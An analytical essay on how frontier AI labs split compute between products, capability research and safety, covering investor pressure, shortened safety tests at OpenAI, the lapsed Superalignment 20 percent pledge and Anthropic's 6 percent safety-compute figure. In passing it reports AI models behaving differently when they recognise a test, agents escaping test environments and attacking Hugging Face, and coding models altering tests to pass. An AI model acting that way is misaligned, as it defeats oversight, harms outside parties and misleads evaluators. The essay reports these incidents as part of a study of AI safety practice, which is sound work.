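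OpenAI argued that the gap mattered because compute was "now a product constraint", and that a lab with too little would have to turn customers away or charge them more, while OpenAI could keep serving hundreds of millions of people. In the passages that Kim quotes, OpenAI doesn't explain how it would divide the new capacity between products and research, or mention safety testing. An investor who put in money because of this memo would expect the chips to produce sales, so it would be awkward for OpenAI to tell that investor later that it had used a large block of them for work with no product.

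Kim agreed with OpenAI that its compute lead would pay off, but by the end of July Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion, compared with a reported $40 billion or so at OpenAI. By then Anthropic had also rented the SpaceX capacity, which OpenAI couldn't have included in its memo's estimate. Compute clearly matters for sales, but OpenAI's lead of about a third evidently didn't make up for its weaker position with businesses.

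OpenAI's leaders disagreed about how much to spend and when to go public. The Information reported that Altman wanted to take the company public as early as the last quarter of 2026 and spend $600 billion on infrastructure over five years. Friar thought the company might not be ready to go public that year and doubted that its slowing revenue growth could support the spending. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans* (2026) relays the claim that Altman left Friar out of some investor talks and some meetings on important financial decisions. Friar had also reported to Fidji Simo instead of Altman since August 2025, an unusual arrangement (Fortune, 2026).

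Altman and Friar replied in a joint statement that they were "fully aligned" on the importance of compute and that both had been directly involved in every consequential compute decision for more than a year. This doesn't quite contradict the report, because two people can be involved in a decision and disagree about it, and they didn't deny that Friar missed particular meetings. The account of the dispute comes from unnamed sources.

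The timing was closer to what Friar wanted. In August, she told staff that the listing would come in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September, Altman ruled out 2026 in an interview (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He said that going public would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety", and that OpenAI didn't feel pressure to do it.

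If this was the real reason, it suggests that investors weren't forcing OpenAI to move faster, and that Altman expected public shareholders to hinder safety work or at least distract from it. But OpenAI had other reasons to wait. Its losses were widening and Anthropic had just overtaken it in revenue, so its shares might have sold for a disappointing price in a 2026 listing.

Training is the obvious place to save money if investors demand profits. The Wall Street Journal reported in April that OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on compute for research in 2028 and to burn $85 billion in cash that year. OpenAI and Anthropic both calculate their profits with and without training costs. OpenAI was heading for a small operating profit in 2026 before training costs, but didn't expect to break even until the 2030s with them included. A spokesperson told the Journal that OpenAI could spend less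 on training but expected a robust return on it.

If investors judge a lab by its profit excluding training costs, it can spend heavily on research without appearing to do worse, but it has to keep its inference bill low relative to sales. If they count all costs, the lab needs a commercial justification for each large run. Safety research could suffer under either measure, because it adds to costs and rarely produces identifiable revenue.

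According to thezvi, Anthropic has told investors that its business will lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to build better AI. Shareholders who accept that will presumably want compute to go to research, though mainly to capability research. thezvi also thinks Anthropic used its S-1 filing to play down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. This is one commentator's reading, and Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to keep the language bland. The filing also warns bluntly of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which would not reassure investors.

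Anthropic gave investors no figure in the draft for what it spends on reducing those risks. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, it told them that safety work takes a lot of resources, that the returns are unclear, and that it has to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety.

### Paying for compute years ahead

Press reports of Anthropic's total commitments range from about $450 billion to $900.9 billion. The lower figure comes from a Wall Street Journal story on a draft of the prospectus and covers only cloud computing agreements, while the higher one includes leases and other purchases. Some contracts also changed between the draft and the public filing; the commitment to Microsoft rose from $31 billion to $44.9 billion. Barron's reports that Anthropic expects to spend another $150 billion to $175 billion under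 agreements without a fixed dollar amount.

If Anthropic spends less with Amazon than it promised, it must pay the difference, and it can cancel the contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach. Anthropic's rent to SpaceX alone will be about $9.3 billion a quarter at full capacity, more than half of Anthropic's $16.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic owes these bills whoever uses the chips, so they don't directly favour customers over research. They matter more when revenue falls short of the forecast. A lab might commit to $10 billion of compute for the year, expecting $12 billion in revenue, but earn only $8 billion. Its customers would be using fewer chips than planned, so researchers could use the rest at no extra cost. But the lab would also need at least $2 billion from another source. It could raise the money from investors, who would want to know how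 sales will recover, or rent the idle chips to another company. A safety team might therefore get more compute at the start of a slump, then lose it if the slump continued.

Anthropic can get through a fairly long slump. The November share sales added about $117.6 billion, before fees, to the $131.7 billion it held in June. Barron's estimates that Anthropic owes about half of the $900.9 billion through 2030, and the two sums together equal more than half of that amount. OpenAI looks more exposed because it expects to use up more than $200 billion before it begins to generate cash.

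An early commitment to buy chips can also help safety research by ending the shortage of computing power. If Anthropic had ordered more chips in 2025, it would have had less need to choose between serving customers and running experiments in the spring of 2026.

### Shorter safety tests

Two reports about OpenAI are the main public evidence that a lab cut the time for safety evaluations. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. Some employees said leaders had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the testing team acknowledged that the schedule was tight and said OpenAI was rethinking its approach, but maintained that the tests were sufficient. The company said it "didn't cut corners" on safety but recognised that the launch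 was stressful.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a new reasoning model. Some also objected that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model instead of the one it released, and that it rarely trained special versions to find out how dangerous a model could become if misused, which requires extra data and training compute.

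OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient, that the versions it tested were basically identical to the final ones, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, which tested o3 for OpenAI before the release, wrote that it had done the work in a relatively short time.

OpenAI's point about automation has some merit, because a lab can finish automated tests sooner by using more chips. If a set of evaluations consists of 50,000 trial tasks that take one chip-hour each, the tests take about six weeks with 50 chips and just over four days with 500. A shorter testing period may therefore be just as thorough if the lab gives the testers more compute. But this only works for tests that run by themselves. Ten biologists trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model can't do two months of work in a week, and neither can the staff who have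 to interpret a worrying result and repeat the test.

Extra testing time is also less useful if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic told investors that this "creates a significant limitation" on its ability to assess its models. Instead of repeating the same tasks, researchers would have to solve this by making the tests more realistic or studying the model's internal workings, both of which take compute as well as time.

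The best-documented events of 2026 concern what labs did after testing and release, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic suspended access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in June and July while it reworked their safeguards. It gave up sales a few months before its listing, so the approaching share sale didn't prevent a costly safety decision. Anthropic also said afterwards that it was working more closely with the US government on tests before release. However, several labs disclosed from July onwards that AI agents had broken out of their test environments, so the tests had not been secure enough.

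In OpenAI's two cases, competitors' launches explain the hurry better than investors do. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's leaders wanted to get ahead of Google and gave safety staff nine days for testing. The company's next big funding round didn't close until October. OpenAI announced a $40 billion investment at the end of March 2025, around the time of the o3 tests, so it had already found its investors when it released the model in mid-April. People who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition for the shorter tests.

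OpenAI put something similar in writing that same month. In a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, it said it might adjust its safety requirements if another lab released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI made no such allowance for investors' wishes. Altman returned to the subject in November 2026, warning that the race between labs could encourage excessive risk-taking, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*.

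Investors may indirectly add to the pressure on a lab to keep up with its competitors, since a lab that falls behind will find it harder to raise money. They can also attach specific conditions to their funding. SoftBank's 2025 investment in OpenAI could have shrunk from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year, though that condition concerned the company's legal form and not its models.

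No public document in these cases shows an investor choosing a training run, stopping one, or ordering a lab to shorten a safety test. The record has large gaps, because Anthropic removed prices, revenue targets and capacity figures from the contracts it published, and OpenAI hasn't made its filing public. Investors can also call a chief executive to ask when the next model is coming, without leaving a document.

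## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20 percent for safety?

In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to one kind of safety research, to protect it from competition for chips. The team at the centre of the plan lasted about ten months. People familiar with its work say it never received anything close to a fifth, but OpenAI worded the promise so loosely that it's hard to say exactly what the company owed.

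### The pledge of July 2023

The promise concerned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system much smarter than people. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike wrote that the company had no way to control such a system. Developers train models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers, and people can't reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than themselves. OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Leike, and gave it four years to solve the problem.

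The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a person at alignment research, then use vast amounts of compute to have it do much of the work. To check that this automated researcher was safe, the team would search it for bad behaviour. The team would also deliberately train some models to misbehave and see whether its tests caught them.

OpenAI stated the pledge twice on the same page, first as "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort" and later as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It also said it expected many teams to contribute, so it had promised the compute to a research problem and not necessarily to the Superalignment team. Work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT would continue separately, which suggests that OpenAI couldn't fairly count it towards the 20 percent.

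Leike seemed pleased with the deal. "20% of compute is not a small amount", he wrote on Twitter, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Most of OpenAI's existing alignment researchers joined the new team.

### The team's requests

The Superalignment team had to get its chips through the same quarterly budget as everyone else at OpenAI. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the budget gave it far less than 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. They said Bob McGrew relayed the refusals and Mira Murati helped make the decisions.

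Five of the sources said the team's trouble getting compute worsened after November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever, who was on the board, had voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. He later said he regretted it, left the board and never returned to work, though he formally stayed at OpenAI until May 2024. According to the sources, he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over its compute. One source disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

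Both versions could be true if the team was short of chips from the start and then lost its best advocate. Sutskever's relationship with Altman may also have been poor before the pledge. In May 2026 he testified that he had considered trying to remove Altman for at least a year before the board's vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026). That means he was considering it in 2022, months before OpenAI announced the team. However, his testimony was about Altman's honesty, so it is weak evidence about who got chips.

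The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for people, which let the team study its main problem before superintelligence exists. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

### May 2024

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", which made it harder and harder to do its research. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company.

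Leike's statement is the best evidence of a shortage because he put his name to it and had run the team. But he didn't give a figure or accuse OpenAI in those posts of breaking the 20 percent pledge. That accusation comes from Kahn's unnamed sources, who probably sympathised with the team. OpenAI could have answered it with a single figure, but didn't respond when Kahn asked for comment.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted to concentrate more on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about how to make much more powerful future models safe. They don't mention compute in the passages Kahn quotes, but their reply suggests a reason for giving the Superalignment team less of it, since the team existed to work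 on future models.

Few people were free to contradict either side. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about this condition, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing the paperwork. But Kahn's sources gave the condition as one of their reasons for staying anonymous, and it may have kept others from talking at all.

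### What "20 percent" could have meant

One of the sources told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. The team didn't know whether it was due 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

The difference is large because OpenAI grew so quickly. Its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, put the company's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. If the pledge referred to the 2023 figure, 20 percent of it was 0.04 gigawatts. The table compares this with other readings:

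| Reading of the pledge | Capacity for alignment | Share of 2024 total | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 total in every year | 0.04 GW | 7% | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 total in every year | 0.01 GW | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 2% of the 2023 total for three years, then 14% | 0.004 GW at first | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has that year | 0.12 GW in 2024, 0.38 GW in 2025 | 20% | 20% |

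For 2025, the most generous reading of the pledge gives alignment 95 times as much capacity as the least generous. The words "to date" suggest that the pledge would not grow with the company, but readers could easily miss them. The South China Morning Post left them out and wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years".

"Secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include capacity that OpenAI had under contract but wasn't using yet. Suppose that by July 2023 it had already signed for all 0.6 gigawatts it had in 2024. Twenty percent would then be 0.12 gigawatts, three times the amount in the table's first row but still about 6 percent of the 2025 total.

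Gigawatts are only a rough guide to computing power, because OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, while its power capacity tripled. A team that kept 20 percent of the 2023 chips would have had about 5 percent of OpenAI's computing power a year later and little more than 1 percent after two years. To keep the shares in the table, it would have needed new chips whenever the rest of OpenAI got them.

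A schedule that starts slowly makes some sense, but it doesn't explain why leaders refused requests when the team did have a use for more chips. The team couldn't run an automated researcher before it had built one, and 25 people might have struggled to use the full amount straight away. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and 20 percent of them would have been about 20,600, or more than 800 per person. At $2.50 per chip-hour, they would have cost about $450 million a year.

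The New Yorker reported in 2026, after an 18-month investigation, that the team had received 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. That figure is second-hand, from a summary on an aggregator site, daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which doesn't specify the period or the total the percentage applies to. The figure supports what Kahn's sources said, but it also matches the slowest schedule the team thought possible. On that schedule, OpenAI was still on track when it closed the team and has until July 2027 to provide the rest. The wording of the 2023 announcement doesn't clearly exclude such a schedule, though few people who read it then would have accepted this as keeping the promise.

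OpenAI promised the Superalignment team a percentage of its computing power but didn't set a fixed number of chips, so the team had to argue for its chips in each budget round like any other team. With a clearer promise, the team could have shown in any quarter whether OpenAI had kept it. For example, if OpenAI had reserved 10,000 specific chips for alignment from October 2023, Leike could have checked in November whether the team had them.

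A more precise promise would have been hardest to keep at the start. In 2023, OpenAI would have had to take a fifth of its capacity, or 0.04 gigawatts, from products or other research just as ChatGPT was growing quickly. By 2025, the same amount was a small part of the total. A lab that fixes an amount in advance therefore gives up the largest share of its capacity in the first year or two, when its leaders are most likely to want the chips back.

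OpenAI also didn't name anyone to check whether it kept the pledge. In the announcement, it said it would share its research and more of its roadmap but didn't offer to publish compute figures. The board of its nonprofit parent could have asked for them, and until November 2023 one of the team's two leaders sat on that board. But Natasha McCauley, who resigned from the board that month, later testified that its members weren't confident they had the information to make good decisions, Courthouse News reported.

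### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

McCauley testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in the spring of 2026. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the company's charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. Several witnesses knew about OpenAI's safety teams, but they don't seem to have been asked about the 20 percent. The judge had told the lawyers not to turn the case into a trial on the risks of AI, according to ABC News.

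Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to the WIRED story *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. That view is to be expected from the team's former leader, and it isn't evidence of how much computing power the team received.

Rosie Campbell had worked on another safety team, AGI Readiness. It studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks), including the risk that a few companies might control most of it. Campbell testified that OpenAI shifted its focus from research toward products while she was there. In cross-examination, a lawyer asked whether she understood that developing AI takes massive amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products needed that much compute but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the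 mission", according to Piedmont Exedra.

Campbell's answer fits her own team's work better than that of Leike's Superalignment team. Researchers can study concentrations of power with few chips or none, but the Superalignment team needed to train models. OpenAI dissolved both teams, so a shortage of compute can't fully explain what happened to its safety research.

The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported, and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict doesn't help settle whether OpenAI kept its promise to the Superalignment team, because Musk's claims were about the charity.

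### OpenAI's safety teams after Superalignment

OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team at the end of 2024. It offered members a chance to find other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the same work, and she left. In its account of the testimony, Piedmont Exedra dates the end of the Superalignment team to about the same time, but OpenAI had disbanded that team in May 2024.

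OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in July 2026, merging it with research under a new vice president as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). This could help safety researchers get chips, because the person who divides the research budget is now responsible for their results too. It could also hurt them if that person mostly cares about making models more capable and no senior executive is left to object.

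The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for these areas, so they mostly disagree about whether this still counts as a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but a group spread across teams may find it harder to make one large request for compute than a team with its own budget.

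Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists other recent departures, including Joshua Achiam, who had led a team on "mission alignment"; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. Axios doesn't connect any of these departures to compute.

OpenAI nevertheless began to put more resources into safety that August, after some of its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It was moving research jobs to more secure computing environments, and many had to wait, but safety and alignment jobs would move first. The headline summary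 of *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described this as shifting resources towards safety.

Priority in that queue was an advantage, because a paused project can't use its chips no matter how large its budget is. The advantage probably faded as the other jobs moved too. OpenAI also wrote that it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research, but it didn't give an amount.

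The announcement gives only one percentage, which is also 20. OpenAI now uses automated systems to monitor its most capable models for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access while the models train or take tests that involve tools. It estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. If the monitored jobs need 10,000 chips for inference, the monitoring needs about 2,000 more. The figure is therefore not 20 percent of OpenAI's total compute. It also does not fulfil the 2023 pledge, which was for research into controlling much more powerful systems.

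Monitoring is more secure in one respect than the Superalignment team was, because OpenAI requires it for these jobs. A manager who wants to run one also has to find chips for monitoring, and a bigger job automatically gets more monitoring chips. But OpenAI made this rule and can change it. The 20 percent could also fall without making anyone less safe if the company finds a way to monitor its models with less computing power.

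In September, Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard, calls the appointment the bare minimum, noting that OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general to add a director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. Still, a director who understands alignment research is better placed than most to ask how much compute that research gets.

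Altman made a new promise that month, to give outside evaluators the same level of access as employees. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because each group gets only the access OpenAI thinks its assessment needs. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and thezvi thinks that is plausible.

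This promise was easier to check than the 2023 one because outsiders have some idea of what an employee can see. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with compute for their own tests, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will assess four claims, none of which is about how much compute OpenAI gives its own safety researchers.

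## How much compute does safety research get today?

Anthropic appears to be the only one of the five biggest labs that has published how much of its research compute goes to safety. It estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI R&D in one sample week, 13 to 20 July 2026. Within research carried out by AI, safety's share was about 12 percent. The company released both figures on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

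Safety work here includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic labelled its workloads as best it could, and when compute served safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability work. It therefore considers the figures conservative, Soni reported for Reuters.

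Labelling mistakes could still inflate the figure. If Anthropic mislabelled 2 percent of its capability compute as safety work, this would add almost 2 percentage points, or about a third of the reported share. Mislabelling 2 percent of safety compute as capability work would remove only about 0.1 points.

Large training runs may explain why safety's share is higher in research carried out by AI. If most of those runs fall outside that category, they lower safety's share of all R&D compute (6 percent) but not its share of the compute used for AI-run research (12 percent). AI-run research can have used at most half of all R&D compute, because otherwise 12 percent of it would exceed the total for safety. If it used 30 percent, safety's share of the remaining R&D compute was only about 3.4 percent.

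Some press reports described the figures wrongly. In a Bloomberg story, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Those percentages are shares of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers, and they cover safety research in general, not just monitoring. The confusion may have come from Anthropic's separate figures on monitoring its agents. It had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, screened every action before it happened, and blocked about one decision in 47,000.

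EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes the 12 percent as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven research of all kinds. This is probably a misreading, because Soni's story and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* both describe it as safety's share within AI-driven research.

### Safety's share of all Anthropic's compute

R&D took roughly 66 to 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Six percent of that R&D share is about 4 percent of all compute spending, or around $14 million a week.

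This is a rough estimate because it applies a figure for one week in July to accounts that end in June. Anthropic was adding capacity for customers that summer, so R&D's share may already have fallen. If it had fallen to half of the total, safety got 3 percent of the total. The estimate also mixes chip use with dollars. If safety researchers mostly run their jobs on older, cheaper chips, their share of the spending is smaller than their share of the chip time.

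A single week can also be unusual. Suppose a lab uses 10,000 chips for R&D, including 600 for safety. When a training run on 5,000 of them ends, the lab switches those chips to serving customers. Safety's share of R&D compute rises from 6 to 12 percent, though safety researchers still have 600 chips. Anthropic had also spent part of June and July reworking the safeguards on two models it had withdrawn, which may have made July's share higher than normal. The company plans to publish its measurements regularly, and a few more weeks of data would show how much the share varies.

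### What the other labs disclose

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published a comparable figure. OpenAI's 20 percent figure is for monitoring rather than research.

OpenAI has been more open about how good its models are. In November 2026 it published internal measurements of perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, including for a model it hadn't released. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI employee, thanking the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. The scores help outsiders see how fast OpenAI's models are improving, but they don't show how much compute its safety researchers get, because OpenAI could halve that amount without changing the scores.

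### Counting publications and people

Outsiders can count what labs publish instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the Anthropic ones to 2021, while DeepMind's index starts in 2023. Finke gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then used a statistical model to estimate how the safety share of each company's publications had changed over time.

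Safety's share of published research was rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind, but had clearly fallen at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic owes its reputation as the safety company mostly to its work around 2023. Finke also suggested a more innocent explanation for the decline, that the people who build products such as Claude Code may have started to publish more. That would lower safety's share even if Anthropic did as much safety research as before.

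The samples are small. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year. If half of one year's posts were about safety, an estimate based on that year alone would have a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points at 90 percent confidence. Finke's method also uses data from neighbouring years, which reduces the error, but the ranges for the three companies still overlap or nearly do.

*How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* also missed a lot of Anthropic's safety research because it didn't include the company's separate alignment blog, the only place many of its posts appear. After a reader pointed this out in the comments, Finke agreed to add the blog in a new version. Another commenter noted that DeepMind does much more science unrelated to language models than the other two labs and can publish it freely, so safety makes up a smaller part of its output.

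A more basic problem, according to the same commenter, is that labs rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a better model. Suppose a lab finishes 100 studies in a year, 10 on safety and 90 on capabilities. If it publishes 8 of the safety studies and 12 of the capabilities studies, safety makes up 40 percent of its publications but only 10 percent of its research. The lab could raise safety's share of its publications just by publishing less of its capabilities research. Finke also counted every publication equally, so a short post counts as much as a project that used thousands of chips for a month.

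Headcounts have similar faults, and labs seldom publish them. Outsiders learned that OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members because its closure became news. The number of safety staff also depends on how a company defines its teams, as the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team showed. Headcounts also leave out AI agents, which now do much of the research. Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's R&D work in February and 26 percent by August, meaning that it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

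### What counts as safety research?

Many projects make a model both safer and more useful. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want and much easier to sell. A study of a model's internal workings might reveal how to detect deception, or how to get the same performance from a smaller model. Labs test whether a model can break into computer networks to learn how dangerous it is, but the same scores are useful to a team building a security product. A coding model that cheats by altering the tests it is supposed to pass is a safety problem, and it also annoys paying customers.

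Anthropic counts work that serves safety and capabilities equally as capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a stricter rule as part of a plan to limit the compute that labs use to improve their models. Any work that improves capabilities would count as capability research, even if it also improves safety. The table applies three rules to an invented lab. It assumes that Anthropic's rule would count work done mostly for safety as safety work.

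| Kind of work | Share of R&D compute | Anthropic's rule | Dean and Larsen's rule | A generous rule: any safety benefit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps only safety | 3% | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Mostly helps safety, somewhat helps capabilities | 3% | Safety | Capability | Safety |
| Helps both equally | 4% | Capability | Capability | Safety |
| Helps only capabilities | 90% | Capability | Capability | Capability |
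| **Total for safety** | | **6%** | **3%** | **10%** |

The lab could therefore truthfully report any of three figures, the highest more than three times the lowest. Comparing Anthropic's 6 percent with another lab's figure would mean little unless both labs used the same rule.

Dean and Larsen also give an example of what a lab might disclose, using an imaginary lab where research that improves capabilities takes 64 percent of all compute and other research takes 4 percent. The 4 percent for other research is 5.9 percent of the lab's R&D compute, so they may have based it on Anthropic's estimate. Another 4 percent of all compute runs classifiers, programs that check whether customers are misusing the models. If the lab counted the classifiers as safety work, it could claim 8 percent instead of 4 without doing any more research.

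There is a good argument for a strict rule about what counts as capability research if the purpose is to slow AI progress. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that wrongly counting harmless work as capability research does much less damage than wrongly counting capability research as harmless, because a lab under a limit will try to relabel whatever it can. They also want a definition that experts would mostly apply in the same way, even when they disagree about how useful a project is. The simplest such definition would count everything a lab does as capability research. Westover and Sheffield reject it partly because it would leave labs no compute for making their models safer.

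A strict rule is less suitable for measuring a lab's safety effort. It would leave out a lot of instruction training and interpretability research, some of which may be among the lab's most useful safety work. The remaining compute isn't all for safety either, since Westover and Sheffield would also leave some narrow product development out of the capability total. A lab that wants to show both its capability work and its safety work could report the compute that serves both aims as a separate category. The invented lab would then report 3 percent for safety alone and 7 percent for both.

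### Is compute what holds safety research back?

A small share of compute may be enough for safety research. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models, and that some of it depends more on human expertise. A researcher needs very few chips to work out how an AI system might deceive its operators, design a test for it or read through records of its behaviour. Many experiments on small models also need little compute.

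In a project that Anthropic described in April 2026, nine AI agents worked on an open-ended safety problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a common forum. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap measured by the task in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in a week.

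Other safety work takes far more compute. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in large models, so researchers have to study those directly. Testers need to train altered versions of a model to find out how dangerous it could become if someone misused it. Testing whether a change to the main training run would make a model safer takes the most compute. For example, a lab might want to test the effect of removing instructions for making weapons from the training data. It can try this on small models first, but it may have to train a large one to be sure that the result holds at that size.

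The table gives rough costs at $2.50 per chip-hour. Only the cost of the agents' project is a reported figure; the other rows are illustrations. The last two rows use the earlier estimate of 22 million chip-hours for a training run the size of GPT-4o's.

| Work | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, test design, reading records | Very few | Mostly salaries |
| The agents' research project | About 7,200 | $18,000 |
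| A set of 50,000 test tasks, one chip-hour each | 50,000 | $125,000 |
| Two training runs at 1% of GPT-4o's size, with and without a change to the data | 440,000 | $1.1 million |
| One extra training run at GPT-4o's full size | 22 million | $55 million |

If Anthropic's safety researchers get about $14 million of compute a week, they could run more than 700 projects like the agents' every week, so chips don't limit work of that size. But one extra training run on the scale of GPT-4o, an old model, would use four weeks of the safety budget, and a new model would probably cost far more. A lab can therefore have plenty of compute for most of its safety studies but not enough for the few largest.

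People who think researchers are scarcer than chips can point out that an extra chip is of little use to a team with no good experiment to run on it. A lab with enough money can order more chips, though they may take a year or more to arrive, but money doesn't guarantee that it will find someone who knows which experiment would reveal a hidden flaw in a model. Even the Superalignment team might have struggled at first to use all the compute OpenAI had promised it.

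Several other researchers, however, had ideas and couldn't get the chips for them. The clearest example is Jan Leike's team at OpenAI. Finke also writes that safety researchers at Google DeepMind seem to have more trouble getting resources, or permission to publish, than those at other labs. That is weak evidence, because it comes from Finke's personal acquaintances and "resources" could mean staff as well as chips.

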